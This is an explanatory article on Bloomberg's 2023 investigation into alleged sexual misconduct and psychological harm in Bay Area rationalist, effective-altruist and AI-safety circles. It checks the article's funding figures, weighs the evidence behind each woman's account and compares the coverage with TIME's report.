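# Bloomberg's 2023 investigation of abuse and psychological harm in rationalist and AI-safety circles

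## What did Bloomberg publish, and about whom?

On 7 March 2023, the magazine *Bloomberg Businessweek* published a long feature by Ellen Huet about three overlapping circles in the San Francisco Bay Area: rationalists, who try to make their own thinking clearer and less biased; effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good; and researchers in AI safety, the field that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm. The print issue of 13 March titled it *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023). Huet interviewed eight women from this scene and concluded that sexual harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" in it. Five women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them, and some described losing work or standing after they complained. The article also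 reported psychotic episodes, two suicides and experiments with psychedelic drugs. Huet linked these reports by arguing that the belief that AI might soon end the world gave people a reason to excuse harm or ignore it.

The article opens with Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who found the rationalists as a teenager, moved to the Bay Area for her career, and later left for Canada after alleging that a researcher she had dated in the Bay Area committed sexual misconduct against her. Huet then covers the money behind AI safety, the doubts of some insiders, the mental breakdowns, and the accounts of other women, where she also describes an earlier episode involving Joseph. The article ends with the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is making paper clips and which sacrifices everything else to it. Huet suggests that the people who study this danger pursue saving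 the world in the same way.

### One article, four headlines

Bloomberg ran the piece under at least four headlines, which suggested different stories. Online it appeared as *Effective Altruism's Problems Go Beyond Sam Bankman-Fried*, which suggests further coverage of a financial scandal. (Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had gone bankrupt four months earlier.) Another headline, *The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (2023), mentions neither the movement nor Bankman-Fried and suggests a story about how an idea affected people. A third, about worry over "killer rogue AI" burying bad behaviour, is the boldest of the four because it includes the article's causal claim. The print title mentions the apocalypse but not the misconduct, which appears in the standfirst, where effective altruism is described as one part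 of a web of "thinking, funding, living, zealotry—and alleged abuse".

Of the headlines, the Bankman-Fried one fits the text worst, though editors usually write headlines, so it would be unfair to hold Huet to every word. Effective altruism (EA) was by then a worldwide movement. Bajekal (2022), in *Want to Do More Good?*, a TIME cover story, counted more than 200 local chapters, from Nigeria to India to Mexico, and more than 7,000 people who had pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity. Huet writes about a far smaller world, mostly in and around Berkeley, and the two organisations that come up most in her account of it are rationalist. Some of the women did describe EA meetups, so the movement belongs in the story, but a reader who saw only that headline would think the accusations were about effective altruists in general, which isn't quite what the article reports.

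### Three groups that share people

The oldest of the three strands starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades. His essays drew readers to LessWrong, a website about reasoning better, and those readers became the rationalist community. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works directly on the danger from AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, ran workshops that taught the community's habits of thought.

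Fan fiction was an odder way in. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* recasts Harry as a strict empiricist who tests his professors' spells by experiment. Joseph first read it at 14, in a Massachusetts suburb where she felt out of place at school, and read it four times in her teens. She told Huet that the story appeals to "smart outsiders". She looked for more of Yudkowsky's writing and found the AI argument, which led her to effective altruism. This sequence (novel, essays, cause, then a move to the Bay Area) explains how some people joined the scene very young and already convinced that its work was urgent.

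Effective altruism began with philosophers at Oxford. In 2009, William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a pledge to give away income, and three years later MacAskill and colleagues set up the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement typically recommended malaria nets, which cost little and may save lives. But AI was part of it early on. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) counts research from what is now MIRI among the movement's original sources, alongside Oxford philosophy and evidence-based philanthropy. AI became a higher priority as more effective altruists took up longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Under that view, preventing human extinction can outrank malaria nets. Huet dates the shift in funding to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a blog post explaining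 why he had come to take AI catastrophe so seriously.

AI safety developed where the rationalist and effective altruist communities overlapped, and it had become a profession by the time Joseph arrived. People of her generation could find a job, a cause and a circle of friends in it. Huet describes group houses where rationalists or effective altruists lived together, parties in those houses, and chat groups with hundreds of members. Many people were polyamorous, meaning they had several partners with everyone's knowledge. Founders, executives, investors and researchers from the AI industry were part of the same social scene. Rochelle Shen, one of the women Huet interviewed, had founded a startup and run a group house on the edge of the community. When Joseph was 22, she was encouraged to have dinner with a startup founder of about 40 because he was close to the investor Peter Thiel.

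This arrangement makes it much riskier to complain. In most professions, the person hiring for a job seldom hears about an applicant's falling-out with a former partner. In a scene like this one, the former partner may live with a colleague of the person hiring, or may be that person. A researcher whom others regard as important to the cause is therefore protected without anyone organising it, because each friend, employer and funder has a separate reason to stay on good terms with him. A newcomer with few friends and no reputation lacks that protection.

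Huet supports this picture with people's recollections and offers no survey or count of how often jobs and relationships overlapped. Some of the recollections come from well-placed people. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told her that people deferred to high-status members who called AI risk vital, and that anyone who didn't see it felt not smart enough. Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, had made a similar point to MIT Technology Review the previous autumn. He said that a few key funders, knowingly or not, selected for ideas they already liked, and that people had to speak the funders' language to rise. Neither was talking about sexual misconduct, but they described a community where the good opinion of a few people counted for a great deal, and the grant records are consistent with that.

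### The money, checked against the records

Huet gives several figures for how AI safety became well funded. They hold up unevenly.

She writes that Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, raised its longtermist grants from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. The 2021 figure is sound. Bajekal reported that the organisation gave more than $440 million that year, 28% of it to longtermist work, which comes to about $123 million. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, the funder's own review by Karnofsky and Berger, gives a similar total (over $400 million) but no longtermist share. The 2015 figure is harder to verify. *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public grants on the movement's main discussion site, puts Open Philanthropy's first longtermist grant in that year, so a total as small as $2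 million is plausible but not confirmed.

"Longtermist" is also a wider label than "AI", since it includes biosecurity and the cost of recruiting more effective altruists. MIT Technology Review put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk alone at $260 million from its founding to October 2022. Funding for other causes grew in the same years. Karnofsky and Berger announced $300 million for charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, three times the 2020 amount. The movement did turn towards AI, but as of 2022 about 63% of the $2.6 billion in grants since 2012 that *Historical EA funding data* lists had gone to global health.

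Huet writes that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2019. The amount is right, but the grant dates from 2020. MIRI (2020) announced it that April as $7,703,750 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna use for their giving, dates its $6,243,750 share to February 2020 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was to give the remaining $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and other funders made up the difference. The 2019 grant to MIRI was much smaller, at $2,652,500, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

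The slip matters little for the article's argument. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, and said it was unconvinced by the institute's approach to AI safety. It gave $3.75 million over three years in 2017, then made the grants of 2019 and 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million. MIRI, an organisation at the centre of the scene, estimated that it would rely on Open Philanthropy for roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021, counting the 2020 grant and what remained of the previous one. Its other donors included the Thiel Foundation, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, who by Huet's account gave $5 million in cash and cryptocurrency.

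Huet also connects Bankman-Fried with nearly $600 million for Anthropic, an AI company started by former OpenAI staff. That figure is the total for an investment round in which he was one of several investors, and he was buying a stake in the company rather than donating to it. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) also lists Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and three other individuals, and according to Anthropic's own announcement, he led the round and others took part. Two of the three individuals, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were senior figures in his group of companies, so his circle's share of the round was larger than his own.

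He gave to longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which Huet calls a $100-million-a-year operation. If anything, that figure is low, since Bajekal found that the fund had committed more than $130 million within four months of its launch in February 2022. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data* counted $97 million for longtermist causes in the fund's published grants. Biosecurity received $30 million of this and AI only $20 million, in 76 grants. Some of the AI grants were as small as $50,000, enough to support one person for six months. Grants of that kind could decide whether people early in their careers stayed in the field.

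### Why March 2023, and why this reporter

The article came out at a bad moment for effective altruism. In August 2022 the movement had been on the cover of TIME, with MacAskill as its friendly and slightly anxious face. FTX declared bankruptcy in mid-November. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when he encouraged him, then a student, to earn a fortune and give it away, and he had also advised the Future Fund. FTX's failure removed a major source of grants and led to public questions about the movement's judgement of people. Bankman-Fried had not yet stood trial when Huet's article appeared. A jury convicted him of seven charges in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in March 2024, as Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* recounts.

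TIME published Charlotte Alter's report on sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism on 3 February 2023, about a month before Huet's article. Many readers therefore took the Bloomberg article as a second round of the same charges, though Huet had probably begun work before Alter's report appeared, since a feature of this length usually takes months. When Huet's article came out, effective altruists had already spent weeks arguing over how common such abuse was and how well their institutions dealt with it.

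Huet covered technology for Bloomberg from San Francisco, and had written before about what researchers call high-demand groups, which ask so much of their members' time, money and loyalty that leaving becomes very hard. In 2018 *Businessweek* ran her investigation of OneTaste, a San Francisco company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation". Former staff and customers told her that the company had pushed people into debt and into sexual acts they did not want, which OneTaste disputed. Both that article and the 2023 one described shared houses, a mission that promised to improve the world, and little separation between work and sex. Her experience would have helped her find and interview people who feared retaliation. It may also have made her quicker to see the same pattern in Berkeley, where no single company or leader was in charge. Later events supported her OneTaste reporting. In 2025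 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the company's founder and its former head of sales of conspiring to obtain forced labour.

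## What sexual misconduct did the article report, and on what evidence?

Huet's article gives two counts that are easy to confuse. Eight women described the general climate to her. They spoke of casual misogyny, and several said influential older men used the scene's acceptance of polyamory and wide age gaps to get more partners. Huet based her judgement that harassment and abuse were distressingly common on these eight interviews. The second count covers only the five women who accused men in the community of sexual assault or misconduct against them.

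Huet doesn't explicitly say that the five are among the eight, though that is the natural reading. Readers also can't match all five to a story. Six women appear as individuals in the passages on misconduct. Three of them (Sonia Joseph, Angela Pang and an anonymous woman) clearly belong to the five, because each describes something a man did to her. Huet writes that "some" of the five asked for anonymity, so there should be at least one more anonymous accuser whose story she doesn't tell. The fifth could be one of the other three women in those passages, one of the two people who accused Brent Dill in 2018, or somebody who doesn't appear in the article.

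The five women also may not have accused five different men. Joseph and the anonymous woman each accuse an AI researcher whom Huet doesn't name, and the article doesn't rule out that they mean the same man. The phrase "assault or misconduct" is also vague, since misconduct can cover anything from a serious crime to behaviour that would get a man disciplined at work. Huet doesn't say how many of the five allege assault and how many allege misconduct.

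### Three accusations

The first signs of trouble that Joseph noticed were small. A rationalist man introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait", "rat" being short for rationalist. She heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and when she asked about them, her peers treated the behaviour as a minor flaw of character beside the threat of an AI apocalypse. Later she had a relationship with an AI researcher from the scene. Joseph accuses him of sexual misconduct, and she reported him to the San Francisco police. Huet doesn't describe what he allegedly did, and at Joseph's request she doesn't name him, because Joseph feared retaliation. (Joseph's dinner with an older man is a separate episode.)

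Joseph said that the allegation split the community and that some people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She continued working in AI after moving to Canada.

The police report is the strongest evidence for any of the six accounts. It means that Joseph made a formal allegation to people with no stake in the scene's friendships or funding. She also took a risk, since knowingly filing a false report is a crime in California. But a police report can't establish whether an accusation is true, and Huet doesn't say whether she read it or what the police did with it. Readers can't easily look it up either, because California lets people who report sex offences keep their names out of the public record.

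The part about Joseph's mental health is harder to assess because Huet quotes nobody who doubted her, so the only evidence of their motives is Joseph's own description. Some of them may have been sincere and still treated her unjustly.

Soon after publication, a pseudonymous commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked whether anyone with power over the researcher had failed to act. The commenter, fenneko, wanted to know whom Joseph had told, whether she had given them a name, and whether an employer or funder had kept supporting the man after hearing it. These are fair questions if the charge is that the community protected him, but they have no bearing on whether he did what she alleges.

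The anonymous woman gives the most serious account of retaliation. She says that a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her and that, after she confronted him, people withdrew job offers and invitations to AI events and cancelled her conference talks. Others in the community told her that misconduct allegations harmed progress on AI safety. She says one person suggested suicide to her as the "agentic" option, using the community's term of praise for people who take bold initiative.

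A withdrawn job offer usually means an email, and a cancelled talk means a changed programme, so Huet could have checked these losses more easily than anything that happened in private. She doesn't mention doing so. One good reason to leave it out is that naming a conference or employer could have identified the woman to everybody involved in the decision. Even with the emails, it would be hard to establish why the offers were withdrawn, since employers seldom put a reason like that in writing.

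Pang was 28 and had got to know rationalists through their posts on Quora, a question-and-answer site. She was overjoyed to find people who thought about the world as she did. She had been trying a vegan diet to reduce animal suffering, and effective altruism's ideas about optimisation also appealed to her. She says someone in the community assaulted her, at first acknowledged he had done wrong, and later denied it. The reversal left her feeling violated a second time.

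Pang told Huet, "Everyone believed me, but them believing it wasn't enough." Pang, who grew up in a violent household, compared the reaction to a day when her family was involved in a domestic violence incident in a grocery store and the other customers stared, then carried on shopping. The man's early admission would be strong evidence if he made it in writing or in front of somebody else, but Huet reports it only on Pang's word.

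### Pressure and demeaning treatment

Rochelle Shen, the founder who had run a group house, told Huet about a woman who mediated a sexual misconduct allegation in the scene. Shen said the mediator repeatedly brought up what the complaint could do to the man, telling her, "You don't want to ruin his career," and also urged her to consider how the community might suffer. Huet doesn't make clear whether Shen made the allegation herself, so Shen may be one of the five accusers or may only have seen how the scene handled someone else's complaint.

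A mediator has to find an outcome that both sides can accept, so some concern for the accused man is part of the role. But repeatedly pressing his interests on one party goes beyond that, and would make almost anyone regret having complained. fenneko guessed that the mediator was a volunteer who did this for acquaintances and didn't work for any organisation. If so, Shen's account is evidence against settling such complaints among friends, and weaker evidence about how any institution behaved.

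Keerthana Gopalakrishnan's account concerns effective altruism rather than the rationalists. Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google Brain in her late twenties, told Huet that at EA meetups, men who already had partners hit on her and lectured her about monogamy being outdated. Gopalakrishnan (2022) had already described this in *Women and Effective Altruism*, a post on the EA Forum. She wrote that a reasonably attractive woman who joins an EA community gets many sexual requests to join "polycules", groups of people linked by polyamorous relationships. She added that some of the men who asked had influence in the movement or funded it. A woman whose career depends on such men takes a risk when she turns one down.

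She edited the post to add that this had happened to her more than three times in less than a year of attending EA events. She wrote that two friends who had been involved for longer reported higher numbers but weren't ready to speak up. One commenter asked whether someone had propositioned her, kept asking, or ignored a refusal. The question was tactless in tone, but the answer does change how serious the charge is. Gopalakrishnan later told TIME that on three occasions in one year, men at informal gatherings tried to talk her into joining polycules, and shamed or pressed her when she said she wasn't interested. TIME also reported that she wrote the post after a particularly troubling incident of sexual harassment, but she declined to make the details public.

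Other commenters on *Women and Effective Altruism* supported parts of its account. An event organiser had heard a few similar reports from women. Another commenter had witnessed some of what Gopalakrishnan described, "and worse". A mathematician who had run support groups for women in her academic departments and spent several years in EA circles agreed that the problems were real, but thought the worst of them were much rarer than the post implied. She softened her criticism after Gopalakrishnan edited the post to make clear that it described her own experience. As far as their comments show, none of these people had seen the specific incidents, so their comments support the general pattern but not those incidents.

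In the post, Gopalakrishnan warned women about New York as well as San Francisco. The director of the effective altruism group in New York replied, apologized for her experience, and offered to discuss what could be done.

Huet's example from the mild end of the scale comes from Jacqueline Bryk, a writer close to the rationalist scene, who recalls a well-known rationalist condescendingly telling her she was a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". Yudkowsky later asked readers to disregard Bryk's allegations unless independent witnesses supported them, because he believed she had started a separate false allegation about him. He wrote more than once that he might be misremembering this, and Bryk does not appear to have replied to him there.

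The remark is an insult, and Huet doesn't connect Bryk with any allegation of assault. The accusations by Joseph, Pang and the anonymous woman don't depend on her account. A woman who wrote on the EA Forum after the article came out gave it a little support, saying that both the remark and the word "ratbait" sounded very familiar, although she mixed only with effective altruists, not rationalists.

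### What a reader can check

The table lists what Huet printed about each account. "None stated" means only that she mentions nothing of the kind.

| Account | Source | Accused | Date | Corroboration | Reply sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph: misconduct by a researcher she dated | Named | Not named | Not given | Report to San Francisco police | None stated |
| Anonymous woman: abuse, then lost work | Anonymous | Not named | Not given | None stated | None stated |
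| Pang: assault | Named | Not named | Not given | None stated, apart from the admission she describes | None stated |
| Shen: mediator stressed the man's career | Named | Neither the man nor the mediator named | Not given | None stated | None stated |
| Gopalakrishnan: pressure to join polycules | Named | Not named | Not given | Her own forum post | None stated |
| Bryk: demeaning remark | Named | Not named | Not given | None stated | None stated |

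Five of the six women gave their names, which should count for a good deal. They work in or near a small field where their next employer may well know the man, and a named person can be questioned and has a reputation to lose. But the article gives few other details, and a reader could not use it alone to identify the man, the year or a second witness for any of the six accounts.

The blanks under "reply sought" mostly follow from the decision to leave those men unnamed, which Joseph, for one, had asked for. A reporter who names an accused man in a story like this has to offer him the chance to answer. Huet did so with Dill, the only accused man she names, and he did not respond. When a man is unnamed, there is less reason to print a reply, and calling him might reveal who has been talking. As a result, readers don't learn whether any of these men would deny the allegation, admit part of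 it, or remember things differently.

The lack of stated corroboration is also weaker evidence against the article than it may seem. Before they print an accusation, magazines commonly ask for messages, documents or the names of friends who heard the story at the time, and they often leave those checks out of the text. Readers have to trust that Huet and her editors did this here. A jury's verdict later supported her reporting on OneTaste, which is some reason to trust her. But outsiders have almost no way to check five of the six accounts (all but Gopalakrishnan's) themselves.

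The missing dates are harder to excuse. A rough period such as "in the early 2010s" or "since 2020" would rarely help anyone identify a woman, even in a scene so small that a year might. Without even a rough date, readers can't tell an old episode from a recent one or work out who was in a position to respond.

Some of the incidents may be old because the women did not feel able to talk about them sooner. A commenter on the EA Forum who was in touch with several of them wrote that they felt safe speaking now that they had left these circles and built separate networks. She added that some might still avoid being identifiable because they had tried to speak up before and found the response traumatic. If so, the delay results from the retaliation that the article describes. It also means that part of Huet's evidence comes from women who knew the scene before they left and might not know what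 had changed since.

fenneko had a further complaint, about how Huet chose the eight. Did all of them agree that abuse was common? Would a woman who had been happy in the community have got into the article? Those questions matter for any claim about frequency. They matter much less for the five accusations, because a woman who enjoyed the same parties can't refute one who says that a man assaulted her after one of them.

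### Corrections after publication

More detail emerged after publication about two of the accounts, both of which the women had written about publicly themselves. The other accounts have not been corrected, but they contain very little that anyone could have corrected.

Pang made the first addition, replying to a reader on the EA Forum who had taken her story as a failure by the Community Health Team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). That team receives complaints and can bar people from the movement's events. Pang wrote that Julia Wise, one of its members, had handled her case "extremely respectfully". Wise had wanted to ban the man, while Pang had hoped for more options than a ban. Pang wrote that other reports about him had since come in, and that she understood he was now banned. Her complaint was far more with rationalist culture, and certain parts of the rationalist community,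 than with CEA. She thought that nobody moderated those circles and that abusers felt empowered as a result.

Pang didn't withdraw the allegation, and wrote that there had not been enough structural support to reach a solution she would have been happy with. She said she would have reported everything far sooner if it had been clear which circles belonged to effective altruism, which to the rationalists and which to neither. She had also noticed sexual harassment at least once at an EA Global conference, where the woman involved quickly called it out and the man apologised. Pang was talking to Wise about how to encourage people to report problems earlier, and was working on a joint statement with the man she had accused.

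Her comment corrects a likely misunderstanding more than a factual error. Huet had not written that CEA mishandled the case, and Pang's remark that belief wasn't enough is consistent with both accounts. But someone who had read only the article would probably think nobody had offered to do anything, when Wise had offered a ban. The comment also clarifies the problem, which was that the one body with a complaints procedure could keep a man out of its conferences but had no authority over group houses or private parties, where much of this social life took place.

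The second correction concerns Gopalakrishnan's forum post. Huet wrote that it was "strongly downvoted" and that Gopalakrishnan eventually removed it. One commenter called this "misleading at best". Haupt (2022), in *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?*, asked on 20 November 2022 why the post had vanished. People who replied cited an archived copy, which showed a net score of 64 points from more than 200 votes.

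The post ended 64 points up, so it was not "strongly downvoted" as most people would understand the phrase, but the record still implies a lot of opposition. Each vote on the forum moves a post's score by at least one point, and votes from established users move it by more. If 200 votes each counted for one point, a net score of 64 would take 132 votes up and 68 down. If some votes counted for more, both sides would have more points and the split would be closer to even. Either way, at least a third of the points cast went against the post. One person in Haupt's discussion suggested calling it controversial, which seems about right.

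Huet seems to have taken the phrase "heavily downvoted" from Gopalakrishnan, who had republished the post on her own website with a note at the top describing its reception in the EA community that way. That is understandable, but Huet could have checked the post's score. A woman who had criticised the post commented that her replies had earned more points than the post itself, and that she felt bad about this because she thought many of the things Gopalakrishnan described were really bad.

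Gopalakrishnan herself asked for the post to be removed. Some visitors suspected censorship because the forum at first displayed a message that they had no access to the page. The forum's developers soon changed the message to explain that when a post is unavailable, its author has usually deleted it. She gave her reasons in *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?* She had hoped to prompt action from within the community, but after a day or two she concluded that this wouldn't happen. The responses felt to her like those of a mob. Some people treated harassment as a statistic that every community has, some thought it no big deal, and some attacked her. She had posted under her real name, and with a full-time job she had no time to answer everybody.

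In the original thread, she said one comment had made her feel very unsafe and led her to take the post down, and she didn't mention the votes. The commenter accepted that her experiences were real but called the post bigoted for how it linked polyamorous men with sexual predation.

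## How did it differ from the TIME investigation a month earlier?

Three of the six women in Huet's passages on misconduct, Gopalakrishnan, Joseph and Shen, had already spoken to TIME and been named in its article a month earlier. But Huet and Charlotte Alter, who wrote the TIME article, focused on different communities and explained the harm differently. Alter also wrote far more about how she had checked her stories.

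| | TIME article | Bloomberg article |
|---|---|---|
| Community in focus | Effective altruism | Mostly rationalist and AI-safety circles |
| Women behind the main claims | Seven who allege misconduct | Eight on the general climate, five who allege assault or misconduct |
| Places | Mostly the Bay Area, also three other US states and abroad | Mostly the Bay Area |
| Stated support for the accounts | People involved, people told soon afterwards, documents, police confirmation | Joseph's police report, Gopalakrishnan's forum post, CFAR's own statements about Dill |
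| Replies from accused men | One man's denial | None; Dill did not respond |
| Main explanation | Polyamory, men's control of jobs and money, poor handling of complaints | Belief that AI may end the world |
| Only in this article | A dispute in a San Francisco group house | Dill's case; psychosis, psychedelics and suicides |

### The same people under different labels

The seven women in TIME allege misconduct within effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, and they hold the movement itself partly responsible. Huet's Bloomberg article treats effective altruism as one part of a larger scene. A commenter on the EA Forum thought that Huet distinguished effective altruists from rationalists more carefully than Alter did in TIME, and that most of Huet's new allegations had more to do with the rationalists.

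Some of the difference is only in the labels, though. TIME says Shen ran an "EA-adjacent" event space, while Bloomberg says she ran a "rationalist-adjacent" group house. An older man who had dinner with Joseph is "connected to EA" in TIME and belongs to "the rationalist sphere" in Bloomberg. Both labels could be right, because the two communities shared so many people. But each reporter tended to describe the same people in terms of the community she was writing about, so readers can't tell which community had the worse problem by comparing the articles.

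The longest case in TIME has the same difficulty. It concerns a Victorian house in San Francisco, run by a man and a woman, where effective altruists, AI researchers, rationalists and startup founders lived together. In late 2021 the man's ex-girlfriend, who says she met him at an EA conference, accused him of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who says he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, passed the accusation on and recommended that he step down. Both women say the other residents then turned on the co-leader.

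Alter reported that only about a third of the residents were effective altruists and that the house had no formal link to the movement, though it regularly hosted EA events. The female co-leader later agreed on the EA Forum that it was "not an EA house", and said that 30–50% of its residents over time were effective altruists. She added that these residents were mainly the ones involved in the harassment she experienced. So the case is relevant to the movement, but it gives no reason to blame the movement's institutions for how the house was run.

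Another case in TIME is much closer to those institutions. A woman said that an influential figure in effective altruism, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview. She was surprised to learn that she would be staying in his home. She says that when she arrived, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Within weeks of publication, the man publicly acknowledged that the story was about him. He was a trustee of the charity that houses CEA, so he was not on the movement's fringe. The incident had happened more than five years earlier, and the woman had reported it to CEA in 2021. The nearest equivalent in Huet's article is Dill, who had volunteered and worked for CFAR.

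### What the reporters showed of their checks

Alter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. TIME describes support for the women's accounts from other people involved in the incidents, people the women had spoken to shortly afterwards, and documents and screenshots from the time. The San Francisco police confirmed that the two women from the group house had filed reports, but would not release the reports or say what steps the police had taken. Alter also saw a Google Doc in which the residents discussed what to do.

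This is better than anything Huet printed about her unnamed men, but the statement about corroboration covers all the accounts at once, so for most of them readers can't tell whether the support was a document or a friend's memory. A friend's memory of hearing a story soon afterwards is good evidence that the woman didn't make it up years later for a journalist, but weaker evidence about what happened.

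Alter also included the male co-leader's account of the house dispute. He denied both women's allegations. He said his ex-girlfriend had made no such accusation in their four years together, and came forward only months after the relationship had ended badly. He said he and the female co-leader had often cuddled, and he thought she was using the allegations to keep control of the house.

A mediator had tried to settle the dispute over two or three video calls. The female co-leader remembers the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome was the destruction of the man's career, and that the women should never go to the police. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can be unhelpful and traumatise people again. Although only the man was accused, she recommended that both leaders step down, because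 others had told her the woman was using the allegations to seize power. In the end, only the man resigned.

Readers can see what the two sides disagree about, though none of this settles who was right. Huet's story about Shen also includes a mediator who worried about the man's career, but it gives readers only two remembered sentences and no reply.

Alter's article also gives the institutions more space. Julia Wise of CEA told TIME that she had handled about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was responsible for behaviour that occurs throughout society, often by people only loosely involved in the movement. Alter also quoted an August 2022 post in which Wise listed considerations she tries to balance, including giving people "a second or third chance". Some forum readers objected that Wise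 hadn't meant those lines for allegations of sexual assault. Another replied that the examples at the end of her post included at least three cases related to sexual misconduct. Alter therefore had good reason to quote the post, but readers could easily conclude that Wise would give a rapist three chances, which the quoted lines don't show.

In her passages on misconduct, Huet doesn't mention asking any institution for comment. This may be partly because nobody could answer for rationalist parties and group houses the way Wise could at least try to answer for effective altruism. CFAR and MIRI could answer only for their own staff and events. Pang made a similar complaint about the rationalists.

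### Two explanations

The women in TIME mostly blamed how the community was organised. According to a 2020 survey, more than 70% of effective altruists were male. They worked, lived and slept with one another, and a few people controlled the best jobs and grants. Several women said polyamory was a key reason the community had become hostile to them, because it let men who controlled careers recruit younger women into relationships while claiming the moral high ground. One was an undergraduate when a speaker at an EA-affiliated conference invited her to dinner after she was one of the few students to answer his probability questions correctly. She says he asked her age and then quickly suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship.

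Alter acknowledged that many people, including women, enthusiastically choose such relationships. She found no current data on how common they were in the movement, only one former EA data scientist's estimate of about 30%. Huet likewise wrote that neither polyamory nor an age gap is harmful in itself.

TIME also reported complaints about a way of thinking, and the best example is the Google Doc from the San Francisco house. One resident asked how to live with someone who had some probability of having done something horrible. Another replied that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that this implied a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had.

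If each of *n* housemates has the same independent probability *p* of having committed assault, the chance that at least one of them has is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 31 housemates this comes to about 27% when *p* is 1% and about 96% when *p* is 10%, so the resident probably assumed a household of roughly that size. The calculation is correct, but it gives the chance that at least one person in a large house has committed assault, before anyone has been accused. The residents had to decide about one man whom a woman had accused, and general rates of assault are only a starting point for that.

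The female co-leader later wrote on the EA Forum about a second calculation, in which an effective altruist in the house calculated the joint probability that the man had done anything wrong and decided it was too far below 100% to justify serious consequences. By her count, there were at least five allegations against him at the time, from women who had not previously known one another. The man's denial in TIME covers the two allegations reported there. If her description is accurate, the mistake was more in the threshold than in the use of probability, because asking someone to move out of a shared house doesn't require near-certainty.

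Huet's explanation centers on the belief that AI might soon end the world. It partly resembles a claim women made in TIME, that high-minded goals give members a "moral shield" by letting them think they are saving humanity however they treat the people around them. Joseph called this a "white knight savior complex". But Alter never discusses the danger from AI in her TIME article, and any noble cause could serve as the shield she describes, even providing malaria nets. Huet's explanation depends on a particular belief about how little time is left.

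The explanations also suggest different remedies. If Alter's sources are right, a trusted complaints process and a separation of dating from hiring and funding would help, and nobody would need to change their mind about AI. If Huet is right, people would still have a reason, even with those measures, to ignore an accusation when the accused man's research seemed important enough. Both explanations could be true.

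Huet's focus on belief also explains why she gave so much space to psychosis, suicide and people's attempts to change their own minds with psychedelics, none of which Alter covered. These episodes fit a story about how an idea can affect people, but they are not evidence of sexual harassment and would have looked out of place in an article about it.

### The same dinner, told twice

Both reporters describe a dinner Joseph had at 22 with a man about twice her age. In TIME's account, the dinner took place in 2018 at a Japanese restaurant in New York, when she was still in college and just starting in AI research. Someone had introduced her to the man, who was prominent in the field. She recalls him arguing that "pedophilic relationships between very young women and older men" were a good way to pass on knowledge, and she felt that he was grooming her. She told her roommate about it, and the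 roommate confirmed this to TIME.

Huet gives no place or date for the dinner. She introduces Joseph here as the woman who moved to the Bay Area for a career in AI, so readers would probably assume it happened there. Huet says people had encouraged Joseph to meet the man because he was close to Peter Thiel, and that he defended sex between grown men and a girl of 12 as normal, and even as a noble way for one generation to teach the next. Joseph says he followed her home afterwards, insisted on staying over and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

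The versions don't contradict each other. "Very young women" is an odd phrase to put next to "pedophilic", and it could be a loose summary of a remark about a 12-year-old. Alter may have left out the walk home for lack of space or because she couldn't confirm it, or Joseph may not have mentioned it to her. The roommate confirmed that Joseph had talked about the dinner, but Alter doesn't say how much the roommate remembered. A roommate who was at home that night might also have noticed a man asleep in the living room, but neither article mentions whether anyone asked.

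The added details changed the mind of at least one reader, an EA Forum commenter who had been very critical of the TIME article. The commenter called Bloomberg's "so much more damning" because it contained disturbing details where TIME had offered people's feelings. Comparing the two accounts of the dinner, the commenter said TIME had not made clear that the dinner might be work-related, had left out the man's insistence on staying the night, and had quoted him as talking about "women", which made "pedophilic" look like the wrong word.

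After the TIME article, some forum readers argued over its wording. One complained that Alter used "grooming" outside its common meaning and stressed the man's age to appeal to people who disapprove of age gaps between adults. Another thought his age was fair to mention because "powerful" alone is so vague. The age Huet printed, "12-year-old", mattered so much because it left little to argue about in the man's opinions, if Joseph remembers them correctly.

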